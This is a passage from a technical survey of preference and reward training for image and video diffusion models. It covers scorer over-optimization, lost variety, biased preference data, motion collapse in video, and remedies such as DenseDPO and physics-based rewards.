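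DanceGRPO also does better in the table than the paper's discussion of hacking suggests. In seven of the eight settings, it trailed DDRL by less than the original model did. The comparison is indirect, but it suggests that after 128 rounds DanceGRPO was still ahead of the original model more often than not. The clear losses to the original came after 256 rounds. Stopping early therefore seems to prevent much of the harm, but it also means a smaller improvement.

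DDRL doesn't need real data. In a lettering test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, its anchor was a set of images from the original model. Lettering accuracy rose from 57% to 82%, slightly below the 85% that Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO reached, but DDRL led them in human votes by 22 and 53 points, respectively. The score on ImageReward, which wasn't used in training, stayed at 1.14 under DDRL but fell to 1.03 under Flow-GRPO and 0.80 under DanceGRPO. The published votes don't compare DDRL with the original model, so they don't show whether people preferred its images to the original model's.

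The method saves memory because it keeps no reference model during training. The extra denoising loss takes time, but computing it once per generated video, instead of at every trained step, cut the network evaluations from 160 to 88 per prompt. Over 256 rounds, this version reached a similar reward to the original on text-to-video (0.636 against 0.627) and a lower one on image-to-video (0.143 against 0.180). The experiments took about a million GPU-hours in total.

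### Combining several rewards

Adding a second scorer might catch flaws that the first misses. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, adding Grounding DINO to HPSv2 made training steadier, but colours were still oversaturated and objects distorted, because HPSv2 dominated the combined reward and neither scorer measures structure.

A generator can also raise its average score while getting worse on one of the qualities being averaged. DanceGRPO achieved its high VideoAlign average on the smaller Cosmos2.5 model even though the text-match part of the score fell by 16% on text-to-video and 28% on image-to-video. DDRL improved all three parts of the score.

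Adding extra rewards can slow progress on the main reward. When He, Ye and colleagues trained a generator on a reward weighted 80% lettering, 10% aesthetics and 10% ImageReward, lettering improved much more slowly than with GARDO. GARDO uses the aesthetics and ImageReward scorers only to spot suspicious images, so the generator isn't trained directly to raise their scores.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, argue that using a single target for all prompts causes some of the trouble. The highest achievable score may be much lower for a simple prompt than for an elaborate one, and pushing for more encourages shortcuts. For each prompt, they collect the images that no other image beats on every scorer and train the generator towards those. A GPT-4o judge checks for early signs of collapse, drops the scorer responsible and returns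 training to an earlier checkpoint.

People preferred the resulting images in nearly 80% of comparisons. With two scorers, 48% of images improved on both, and with four, only 17% improved on all of them, so most images still got worse or stayed the same on at least one. The 48% and 17% figures are based on reward models' scores, so they are subject to those models' errors.

### A scorer that looks for artifacts

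Hong and colleagues' own remedy, ArtifactReward, fills the specific gap they had found. It asks the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and the reward is

p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no)),

where p is the model's probability for each answer. The weights of the model don't change. Instead, an automatic procedure improves the question using about 200 labelled images. It finds images that the model gets wrong, has a language model suggest what is wrong with the question, and keeps the rewrites that work best. The final version mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate surrealism.

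ArtifactReward was right on 80% of the 202 pairs. The same team selected the tuning images and the test pairs, so it may be less accurate on other generators' faults. Whether it helps in training matters more. The table shows realism scores for two sizes of Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates the images.

| Training reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
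|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| Prompt-match model | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every case but often lowered the aesthetic score, for example from 0.61 to 0.55 for the smaller model trained on HPSv2, probably because the colours became less vivid. It also requires running a seven-billion-parameter model on every training image.

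Without ArtifactReward, training on each reward made the small model's images more realistic by GPT-4o's ratings, despite the distorted objects. Only the larger model's images became less realistic, when it was trained on HPSv2 or on Grounding DINO. A stronger generator has more realism to lose, so results on small models may understate the risk.

GPT-4o and ArtifactReward are both prompted vision-language models, so they may miss the same flaws, in which case the table would overstate the improvement. On a second benchmark, with two fine-tuned judges, the gains in perceived quality were smaller. The score rose from 0.424 to 0.446 for the small model trained on HPSv2, but only from 0.448 to 0.449 for the one trained on the combined reward.

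ArtifactReward is also fixed, so a generator trained against it for long enough could exploit its errors too. Su and colleagues' method, CoRe, keeps updating the reward model. Before each update to the generator, CoRe trains the scoring part of the reward model for ten steps on the generator's latest videos. The reward model learns to rank good real videos above both generated videos and poor real ones. The comparison with poor real videos is meant to teach it to judge quality rather than just detect generated videos.

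CoRe raised Wan2.1's overall VBench score from 83.96 to 84.92 and avoided the collapse seen with a fixed reward. But VBench's image-quality score fell from 67.9 to 64.4, almost as low as under the fixed reward after 1,000 steps. Much of the overall improvement came from more motion. All of these scores were computed automatically.

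## Does preference training narrow what a generator produces, and whose taste does it follow?

A generator can become repetitive during preference training even if its images have no visible faults. Images for the same prompt can become more alike, so that eight attempts at "a portrait of an old man" show nearly the same face. Images for different prompts can also drift towards one look, so that a watercolour and a night scene both come out bright and glossy. Either effect can occur alone. For example, a generator that made the same watercolour every time for one prompt and the same dark photograph every time for another would show the first effect but not the second.

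### Measuring variety

A common measure is LPIPS, a distance between two images. It runs both through an image-recognition network and compares the network's internal responses at each location. Identical images have a distance of 0. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) averages this distance in two ways. LPIPS-P uses only pairs of images for the same prompt, while LPIPS-A uses all pairs. With 40 prompts and equally many images for each, fewer than one pair in 40 shares a prompt, so LPIPS-A mostly reflects differences between prompts.

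The team trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise an aesthetics predictor's score, using 40 simple animal prompts:

| Method | Aesthetic score (trained) | LPIPS-A | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TDPO | 6.78 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV with KL penalty | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAS (search, no training) | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |

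The DDPO and DRaFT figures come from the last checkpoint before obvious over-optimization, so the models had lost much of their variety before their images visibly degraded. TDPO, a reinforcement-learning method designed to limit over-optimization, lost the most variety.

DAV, the team's own method, searches for varied, high-scoring images during sampling, then trains the generator to reproduce them. The training stage uses the direction of KL divergence that favours covering everything the search found, which is the opposite of DMPO's. Since DAV also adds a search, the table doesn't show how much of its variety comes from the choice of direction. The search is also the part of DAV that needs the most compute. DAS keeps all the variety by searching without changing the generator, but it has to repeat the search for every image a user requests.

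LPIPS is an imperfect measure of variety. Moving the same dog from left to right raises the distance, as do random artifacts, but the distance can be small between two different people in the same pose and lighting. Losing variety can also be an improvement, as when a generator stops drawing dogs with five legs.

### How a modest majority becomes a uniform style

Variety can disappear even when the reward model is exactly right about the public. Suppose a prompt leaves the style open, 60% of people prefer style A and 40% prefer style B. The Bradley-Terry model represents this as a score gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.405. If the reference model produces both styles equally often, the ideal trained model produces A exp(0.405 / β) times as often as B:

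| β | A's frequency relative to B's | Share of images in style A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98.3% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.97% |

At β = 1, the mix of images happens to match the mix of tastes. At β = 0.05, the 40% who prefer B almost never see it, even with careful voters and an accurate scorer. Without any KL penalty, the optimal generator produces only A. Training for a Nash equilibrium doesn't change this when there are only two styles, because always producing A beats any mixture.

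Whether images for different prompts also come to look alike depends on which styles people vote for. If most people want watercolours of gardens and photographs of cars, the images for each prompt become uniform, but gardens and cars still differ in style. If most people want glossy pictures of everything, variety shrinks both within each prompt and between prompts.

### Preference mode collapse

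In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), "preference mode collapse" means convergence on a narrow range of high-scoring outputs. The team treats it as a form of reward over-optimization and blames the scorer's built-in leanings. Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 800 prompts for each of four qualities:

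| Quality | What the prompts specify | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Age, ethnicity, gender and facial features | Average similarity of faces, according to a face-recognition network |
| Style | One of 27 art styles | Coverage of a collection of real paintings |
| Layout | Two to five objects of one kind | One minus the average overlap of object positions |
| Tone | Saturation, contrast or brightness | Sum of the standard deviations of these three values |

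For style, the program matches each generated image to the closest real painting and counts how many different paintings are matched. It then estimates what share of the collection would be matched with unlimited generated images, and divides this by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings.

Only the layout measure compares images for the same prompt. The other three compare images across prompts that specify different things, so a poor score means the generator doesn't follow the prompts. These three measures don't show how varied its images are when the prompt is just "a dog".

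The team trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward. Lower is more varied for faces, and higher is more varied for the other three qualities:

| Method | Face similarity | Style | Layout | Tone | HPSv2.1 (trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
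| SRPO | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.296 |
| D²-Align | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.343 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward but lost three quarters of its style coverage. Adding CLIPScore to the reward raised Flow-GRPO's coverage to 0.133 but lowered DanceGRPO's further, to 0.108.

D²-Align is the team's correction. They had noticed that HPSv2.1 overrates glossy images, and that adding "realistic" to the prompt given to the scorer lowers a glossy image's score. D²-Align learns a numerical substitute for such a word. HPSv2.1 compares an image's vector with the prompt's vector e, and D²-Align replaces e with

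e₋ + 1.5 (e₊ − e₋),

where e₊ and e₋ are e + b and e − b, rescaled to length 1. Apart from the rescaling, this equals e + 2b. The first stage freezes the generator and spends 3,000 steps finding the b that gives its images the highest corrected score. The second stage freezes b and trains the generator on that score for 20 steps. The first stage thus shifts the scorer's target towards what the original generator already produces, which may be why variety survives.

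DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO ran for 300 steps, while SRPO and D²-Align ran for only 20. The steps are not equivalent, but the two short runs kept their variety and also reached lower rewards, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the correction from that of lighter training. A cleaner test adds the learned b to DanceGRPO and changes nothing else. Chen, Hu and colleagues report that this also gave a better balance of quality and variety.

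Twenty raters noticed the difference when they looked at 80 sets of images and chose the model that best showed the requested variety. For tone, D²-Align received 33.7% of the votes and the original FLUX 26.7%, while DanceGRPO received 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. In a separate vote on overall preference, D²-Align received 48.2% against four alternatives.

### Photographs as the preferred examples

The uniform look may start with the preference data. In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out that both images in a typical pair are generated, so even the winner can have unnatural colours or local defects. They found that training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on preference pairs often made images smoother without consistently making them more realistic. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on reward scores raised predicted preference but made the style more uniform.

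Their alternative uses professional photographs as the winners. For each photograph, a program finds the most eye-catching region and an old inpainting model repaints it, usually badly, to create the loser. Training first moves the generator towards the photographs, then applies Diffusion-DPO to the pairs.

| Generator and training data | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA (image quality) |
|---|---|---|---|
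| SD 1.5, none | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| SD 1.5, 851,000 labelled pairs | 21.03 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| SD 1.5, 512 photograph pairs | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, none | 22.42 | 10.03 | 4.09 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, 851,000 labelled pairs | 22.70 | 10.79 | 3.96 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, 512 photograph pairs | 22.80 | 12.77 | 4.26 |

The labelled pairs are from Pick-a-Pic v2, and the comparison uses ordinary Diffusion-DPO. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the second stage alone raised HPSv3 only to 6.11 and the first stage alone to 6.83, so much of the benefit comes from imitating good photographs. Using more than 512 pairs added little. Participants in an 18-person study also preferred the photograph-trained version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to the models it was compared with.

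These 512 pairs needed no new labels, but they still depend on human taste. The photographs came from HPDv3 and had already been selected for their aesthetics. Chen, Deng and colleagues then kept the more colourful ones and picked the 512 with the highest PickScore. The HPSv3 gain is the least convincing, because that scorer was trained on HPDv3.

It isn't clear that the images have to be real, either. When the team replaced the photographs with popular AI-generated images from the sharing site Civitai and applied the same two stages, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored higher on all six automatic measures, though none of them assesses variety. The evidence that photographs reduce the uniform look comes mainly from example images, where further training on photographs gave a Flow-GRPO model more natural light and colour.

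### Whose judgements are in the data?

The preferences of a few dozen people can determine how a widely used scorer rates images. The choices in HPDv2 came from 57 people, who made about 14,000 each. Pick-a-Pic has thousands of contributors, but they are people who chose to use an image-generation app.

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) lists five general preference datasets, including these two and ImageReward's, and marks none as having labels suited to studying individual users. But Pick-a-Pic v2 records user IDs, so a researcher could reconstruct each person's history.

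Scorers built on such data may fit the tastes of other populations poorly.

Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model*, compared four of these scorers with human ratings from SEA-VL, a collection of images about Southeast Asian cultures. VisionReward gave the higher score to the image that people had rated higher in 46.6% of 500 sampled pairs. UnifiedReward did so in 44.2%, ImageReward in 39.4% and HPSv2 in 38.4%.

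Random guessing would score between about 46% and 54% on most sets of 500 pairs, so VisionReward is no different from chance and the last two are clearly worse than chance. Ties count as failures, which may explain UnifiedReward's result but probably not those of ImageReward and HPSv2, whose scores rarely tie.

The cause is less certain. The team describes the pairs as random and doesn't mention matching their prompts, and these scorers are unreliable when the prompts differ. The test also has no comparison group of raters from elsewhere, who might have disagreed with the scorers just as often.

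The same team adapted SDXL to the region by fine-tuning it on local images, then averaging the new weights with the original ones. When the regional version made up a quarter of the average, native speakers' mean score for cultural correctness rose from 1.49 to 1.57 on a three-level scale. Without the averaging, it fell to 1.43. This is ordinary fine-tuning, not preference training, but it shows that a regional model can lose quality if it moves too far from the general one.

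### Gender and ethnicity

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu et al., 2025) looked for social bias in preference data by finding pairs in which one image shows a man and the other a woman doing the same thing. Raters more often chose the man for 18 of 26 activities in HPDv2, and the woman for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic. If each activity were equally likely to favor either gender, splits at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time for HPDv2 and 48% for Pick-a-Pic, so the counts alone are weak evidence of a general preference.

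Images of White people accounted for 43% of the ethnicity preferences in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic. These shares also depend on how many images showed each group.

The team then compared two video generators with versions trained on preference rewards. InstructVideo is ModelScope trained with HPSv2, and T2V-Turbo is VideoCrafter-2 trained with HPSv2.1 and two video scorers. Vision-language models labelled the people in the videos, and the models' gender labels agreed closely with human labels.

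| Share of videos | ModelScope | InstructVideo | VideoCrafter-2 | T2V-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, when the prompt names an ethnicity but no gender | 74% | 76% | 88% | 92% |
| White people, when the prompt says only "person" | 97% | 98% | 89% | 89% |

The shares of White people are recalculated from the deviations from an equal split that Cai and colleagues published. They describe an equal split as one in seven, but that would give some groups negative shares. The shares add up to 100% if the split covers only the groups that appeared, which was five for three of the models and four for T2V-Turbo. On this reading, the drop in White overrepresentation that they report for T2V-Turbo almost disappears.

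Most of the imbalance was there before preference training, which added two to four points to the share of men. A further experiment gives stronger evidence that rewards matter. The team trained video models with reward models that favoured men or women, and the gender balance of the videos shifted in the favoured direction. A developer could use the same technique to counteract a bias.

### Training for more than one taste

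One approach is to soften the labels. *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses PickScore to estimate how likely people are to prefer each image in a pair. The method reduces the pair's influence when the estimate is close to 50%. If the estimate is 60%, it multiplies the DPO margin by a factor proportional to 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. Training is 26 times faster than with Diffusion-KTO.

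But the method always treats the higher-scoring image as the winner, so it never trains the generator towards the image that the other 40% prefer. It slows the drift towards the majority's style but doesn't set a point where the drift stops. PickScore's estimate also can't distinguish a public split between two strong preferences from one that hardly cares.

Another approach is to learn what each person likes. Maerten and colleagues collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images from some 200 people, with around 15 ratings per image. Their predictor uses the image, the prompt, the rater's demographic details and a vector learned for each rater. For a new user, it uses their ratings of 15 images to find the five most similar people in the training data, then blends those people's vectors.

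For new users, the predictor chose the image the person had rated higher in 66.3% of pairs. HPSv3, which has no information about the user, did so in 64.3%. The two-point gap suggests that much of what is predictable about a person's choices is taste they share with others. On pairs where users disagreed, the predictor was right 61.4% of the time for people in its training data and 55.2% for new ones, with 50% expected by chance.

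To produce personalized images, the team left the generator alone and had a language model rewrite the prompt. Each round tries 20 versions and keeps the one whose image the predictor scores highest, for up to five rounds. One personalized picture can therefore require 100 generated images. Six users then made 7,650 comparisons, which the team converted to ratings on an Elo scale, as in chess:

| Images | Rating |
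|---|---|
| Optimized for the person judging | 1065 |
| Optimized for another user | 1038 |
| Not optimized | 1016 |
| Optimized for HPSv3 | 959 |
| Optimized for Q-Align (a quality scorer) | 922 |

On the usual Elo scale, a person would choose an image optimized for their own taste over one optimized for somebody else's about 54% of the time, and over an unoptimized image about 57% of the time. Personalization helps, but images optimized for other people's taste also gained 22 points over the unoptimized images, compared with 49 for personalized ones.

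The predictor also steered images for younger users towards more saturated colours. Maerten and colleagues conclude that general scorers apply the taste of their dominant raters to everyone, as if it were universal. The example is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't show who those raters were.

Other methods avoid generating so many candidates or training a separate model for each user. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) learns a small set of preference dimensions that all users share, fits each user's reward from their past choices, and uses it to guide a frozen generator. *Personalized Image Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collaborative Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies users' likes and dislikes to editing. When a profile lists unicorns and rainbows as likes, for example, the method produces a playful version of a helmet or a guitar. Maerten and colleagues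 caution that much of the earlier work was tested on invented profiles instead of real people. *Sell It Before You Make It* (2025) describes a compromise used at Alibaba, where the system models the preferences of groups of shoppers to generate pictures of products that don't exist yet.

### When users benefit from less variety

Some narrowing helps users who want a good picture on the first try. In the earlier example, a generator that always produces style A gives 60% of users the style they prefer. One that produces A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time does so for only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Following the majority therefore works better for a single image. Nearly every image generator already gives up some variety for quality in a similar way, through classifier-free guidance.

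The advantage reverses when users can choose from several images. If the mixed generator produces four images, 93% of users find at least one in their preferred style, while the uniform generator still satisfies 60%.

A user who wants style B could also ask for it, if the generator still follows such requests. The collapse in DivGenBench is hardest to defend when it doesn't. When prompts asked for dark or black-and-white pictures, generators trained with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO tended to produce their usual look anyway.

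## Why is video harder than still images?

Preference training can narrow a video generator's output to clips that barely move, a problem with no equivalent in still images. Errors have little chance to appear in a nearly still clip, so raters and reward models often rank it above a livelier one. Faults that come and go within a clip also make video harder to judge, and each clip generated during training takes far more computing time than an image.

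### How well do raters agree about motion?

People agree fairly well about motion when asked specific questions about a specific object. *MotionInsight* (Zhan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collected scores for 5,713 generated videos and 1,166 real ones. For each video, three trained annotators from a group of 21 watched one named object, such as a volleyball, and scored it on three questions. The table shows their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) and the average scores for 166 difficult prompts, apparently on a scale from 1 to 5.

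| Question | Alpha | Real videos | Seedance 2.0 | Sora 2 | Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the object keep its identity and shape? | 0.80 | 4.74 | 3.81 | 3.79 | 3.19 |
| Does it move smoothly, without jumps? | 0.68 | 4.92 | 4.14 | 4.11 | 3.64 |
| Does it obey basic physics? | 0.74 | 4.81 | 3.08 | 3.51 | 2.25 |

Raters agreed least on smoothness, perhaps partly because generated and real videos differ least on it. If the alphas include the real videos, which mostly score close to 5, agreement on generated videos alone is probably lower.

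Raters can agree about a video's physics and still be wrong. Zhan and colleagues wanted to know whether motion looked realistic from everyday experience, not whether it satisfied the equations of physics. If a ball falls slightly too slowly and nobody notices, all three raters give the video the same high score.

The annotators were also students and researchers with experience in video understanding, so their scores are weak evidence of what lay viewers miss. A volunteer who had neither annotated videos nor been trained to do so ranked the test videos much as the annotators did, with a correlation of 0.77 for physics. But this was only one person, and errors that both the volunteer and the annotators missed would not lower the correlation.

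### How raters' choices slow a generator down

Comparing whole clips is harder than answering questions about one object. For *DenseDPO*, a team led by Snap Research generated two five-second videos for each of 30,000 prompts, each video starting from different noise. Annotators chose the better video or declared a tie, based on how well each matched the prompt, its visual quality and its consistency over time. About two thirds of the pairs were ties, which left roughly 10,000 for training.

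Two videos generated from the same prompt but different noise usually move differently. One may be clean but almost still, while the other shows the requested action with a distorted leg. Current generators handle slow scenes well and fast ones badly, so annotators comparing two clips often chose the slower one. Their instructions didn't mention the amount of movement, and it mattered only if the prompt described it.

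The team trained a generator on these pairs with ordinary DPO. They measured movement by dynamic degree, the percentage of videos that the benchmark VBench classifies as moving. On MotionBench, a set of 419 prompts about energetic human actions, dynamic degree fell from 83.69 to 72.55, even though almost every other score improved. The team made five videos per prompt, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

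### Matching the motion and labelling each second

The team first changed how they made the pairs. They took a real video x, mixed it with random noise ε, and had the generator denoise the result from there:

starting point = (1 − η) x + η ε, with η between 0.65 and 0.8.

A generator can make two videos of the same scene by partly noising a real video and denoising it, then repeating this with different noise. The early denoising steps determine the overall motion, and the generator skips them, so both videos keep the real video's motion. They differ in details such as hands and faces, and neither can be preferred for having much less motion.

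With one label per video, training on these pairs preserved more of the movement than ordinary DPO did. But image quality and the match to the prompt improved less, partly because such similar videos give the model less to learn from.

Training on similar pairs can also harm the model. The team blurred the central sixteenth of 5,195 real images and measured the error of the image generator FLUX in the untouched area around it. That error grew as the blur got stronger. Since DPO raises the model's error on the losing example, it can make the model worse at the parts of a video that were fine in both versions.

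The full method, DenseDPO, collects a label for each second. This is possible because the two videos follow the same motion, so the third second of one corresponds to the third second of the other. Let m_f be the part of the DPO margin that comes from second f, counted in favour of the first video. The label l_f is 1 if the first video is better in that second, −1 if the second video is better and 0 for a tie. The loss is

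−log σ(l_1 m_1 + l_2 m_2 + … + l_5 m_5).

Suppose a dancer looks better in the first video for two seconds, then her arm melts, and the second video is better for the last two. The labels are 1, 1, 0, −1, −1. Moving the model equally towards the first video throughout doesn't lower the loss, because the terms cancel. The model has to learn from whichever video is better at each moment. More than 60% of the pairs had mixed labels like these. With a single vote per pair, the result would have been either a tie or a reward for the faulty seconds along with the good ones.

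| Training | Dynamic degree | Motion smoothness | Imaging quality | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.69 | 93.56 | 56.26 | 0.261 |
| Ordinary DPO | 72.55 | 97.43 | 61.20 | 0.355 |
| Matched motion, one label per video | 79.95 | 97.11 | 59.84 | 0.347 |
| DenseDPO | 84.73 | 97.33 | 61.52 | 0.359 |

The first three columns are VBench scores on MotionBench, and the last comes from VisionReward. DenseDPO kept the movement and matched ordinary DPO on the other scores. In a separate comparison on 128 prompts, human raters judged DenseDPO's videos much more dynamic than ordinary DPO's and about equal in other respects.

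DenseDPO used 10,000 labelled pairs instead of 30,000, but labelling each pair second by second took longer, so the total annotation time was about the same. That time was better used, though, because more than 80% of the pairs had at least one second with a clear winner.

The benefit of labeling short segments comes from telling the model which seconds were better, rather than from raters being more careful. When the team reduced each pair's segment labels to a single majority vote and trained on that, the results were about the same as with ordinary whole-video labels. Half-second labels worked about as well as one-second labels but took twice the effort, and two-second labels did worse.

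### Automatic judges and longer clips

The same team tested how often automatic judges agree with human choices on one-second segments and on whole five-second videos, leaving out ties:

| Judge | One second | Five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 61.2% | 51.2% |
| LiFT | 65.0% | 55.5% |
| VideoReward | 71.9% | 59.7% |
| VisionReward | 72.5% | 62.1% |
| GPT o3 | 70.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT o3, majority vote over one-second segments | 70.0% | 70.6% |

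Part of the drop may come from the question itself, since when each video is better for part of the time, the overall winner depends on how a person weighs the parts. But GPT o3 recovered almost the entire loss when it judged each second separately, so the longer clip contained the necessary information and the model missed it.

These machine labels were good enough to train on. With GPT o3 labelling each second of video, DenseDPO scored 0.842 for matching the prompt and 0.368 for visual quality, compared with 0.863 and 0.376 with human labels. However, the machine-labelled set had 5.5 times as many videos, and GPT o3 failed to interpret complicated actions such as cartwheels, partly because a one-second segment is too short to contain one.

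Newer general-purpose models still judge motion poorly. Zhan and colleagues found that the rank correlation between model and human scores for physical plausibility was only 0.25 for GPT-5.4 and 0.17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their own judge, MotionInsight, reached 0.73. It tracks points on the object through every frame, estimates camera movement separately, and passes both to a vision-language model along with 16 sampled frames.

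The tracking matters a great deal. Without it, the same training with only the 16 frames gave a correlation of 0.45, and supplying 64 frames lowered the correlation to 0.40. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the extra frames make a small fault harder to detect by adding repetitive background. They also warn that a generator trained against MotionInsight could learn to exploit it.

### What does a video reward model reward?

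VideoReward, which many papers call VideoAlign, is the reward model behind several of the video results in earlier sections. It comes largely from the team that made Flow-GRPO. They fine-tuned a vision-language model on human judgements of videos from recent generators, most of them longer than five seconds. The model gives three scores:

- visual quality, for how good the frames look;
- motion quality, for how natural the movement is;
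- text alignment, for how well the video matches the prompt.

One reward model scores separate qualities of a video and averages those scores to get an overall score. VisionReward also scores separate qualities, but it learns how much weight to give each one from people's overall choices, so the weights can reflect the raters' preference for slow clips.

*DenseDPO* compared 10,000 generated videos with frozen copies, each made by repeating one frame for the full five seconds. VisionReward scored the frozen copy higher than the original in 68% to 71% of cases, depending on which frame was repeated. VideoReward did so in only 18% to 20%. VisionReward's published weights lower a video's score for object movement and raise it for steadiness.

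This makes VideoReward look like a safe choice for training, but Choi and colleagues found otherwise. They trained the text-to-video model Wan2.1 with RVM, their velocity-regression method, and changed only the mixture of rewards:

| Training reward | Dynamic degree | VBench overall |
|---|---|---|
| None, without guidance | 54.17 | 76.02 |
| None, with guidance | 65.28 | 83.10 |
| VideoAlign's three scores | 2.78 | 71.04 |
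| HPSv3 in place of VideoAlign's visual quality | 5.56 | 80.39 |
| The same, plus an optical-flow reward | 75.00 | 84.13 |

These dynamic degrees all correspond to whole numbers of videos out of 72. If so, training on VideoAlign alone reduced the number of moving videos from 39 to 2, and replacing visual quality with HPSv3 left 4. Yet with HPSv3, the overall VBench score was higher than the unguided original's, so the training would have looked successful by that score alone.

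VideoReward can pass the frozen-frame test and still cause this collapse. The test compares a normal video with a completely still one, but training can lead a generator to produce videos that move slightly. These videos may look natural enough to get a good motion score, while their clean frames raise their appearance scores.

The collapse is not inevitable. When *PhyMotion* (2026) trained a different small generator on VideoAlign's motion score alone, the share of moving videos fell only from 63% to 57%. That run had no separate reward for appearance, which may explain the difference. It also used a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the original, whereas Choi and colleagues' default method has no such constraint.

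### When the reward and the test measure the same thing

Optical flow is an estimate of how far each pixel moves from one frame to the next. Choi and colleagues' motion reward applies a flow-estimating network called RAFT to eight pairs of neighbouring frames. For pair k, it averages the movement of the fastest 5% of pixels to get m_k, and the reward is

average over the eight pairs of min(m_k / τ, 1), where τ = 6 × min(height, width) / 256.

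For their 480 × 832 videos, τ is 11.25 pixels. A pair whose fastest pixels move 5 pixels scores 0.44, and any movement above 11.25 pixels scores 1. At 15 frames per second, an object moving 11.25 pixels per frame would cross the width of the picture in about five seconds.

Dynamic degree is almost the same measurement. *VBench* (2024) also runs RAFT on neighbouring frames, and it averages the largest 5% of the movements to decide whether a video is static. The score is the share of videos that are not static. *Improving Motion in Image-to-Video Models via Adaptive Low-Pass Guidance* (2025) notes that the test first labels each interval between frames as moving or still, and that its thresholds depend on the resolution. The dynamic-degree formula in *WorldArena* (2026), a benchmark for models that simulate a robot's surroundings, has the threshold τ in the same form.

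The reward differs from VBench mainly in giving partial credit rather than a yes or no. The rise to 75.00 therefore shows that training raised the quantity it rewarded, but not that the movement was realistic or matched the prompt. The lead over the original model with guidance is only seven videos out of 72, which could be chance.

VBench's motion smoothness score stayed at about 98, which suggests the extra movement wasn't just jitter. But the trained generator scored 95 for showing the right human action, compared with 96 for the untrained model with guidance, so the extra movement didn't produce more of the requested actions.

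Optical flow also can't distinguish a running dog from a camera that pans past a sleeping one. To reduce this problem when training the image-to-video model SkyReels, Choi and colleagues subtracted the median movement of all pixels, which removes most of a steady pan. They also set the reward to zero below 3 pixels of movement, with a peak at 5 and a return to zero at 8, so that ever faster movement doesn't keep raising the reward.

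On SkyReels, dynamic degree rose from 64.63 without guidance to 72.36 with RVM. DiffusionNFT and RAM scored only 47.56 and 51.22, although both used the same mixture of rewards, so dynamic degree depends on the training method as well as the reward. At the model's full resolution, RVM scored 49.19, above the original model with guidance (38.62) but below the original model without guidance (54.10).

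A higher dynamic degree is not always better, either. A video of a sleeping cat should have very little motion. *VBench* introduced the measure because some generators made static videos even for prompts that described movement, and scored well on consistency tests as a result. The measure is good at detecting this failure, but it doesn't specify how much a particular scene should move.

### Checking movement in a physics simulator

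*PhyMotion* describes a reward for realistic human movement that doesn't depend on how the pixels look. A program reconstructs the person's body in 3D in each video frame, then transfers the movement to a jointed figure with realistic mass and joint limits in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The simulator estimates the forces that would produce the movement.

From this the program computes three scores between 0 and 1, all higher for more realistic movement:

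| Score | What lowers it |
|---|---|
| Body movement | Joints that turn too fast or too far, body parts that pass through each other |
| Contact | Sliding feet, feet below the floor, floating, loss of balance |
| Forces | Excessive force in the joints or against the ground, unusually high effort |

The reward is their average. For example, the generator Causal Forcing scores 0.927, 0.739 and 0.948 before training, for a reward of 0.871.

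These checks can reveal faults that are hard to see from one camera angle. In one example, the frames seem to show an ordinary arm swing, but the reconstruction shows the hand passing through the hip. In another, a baseball pitch looks reasonable but would require impossibly strong joints.

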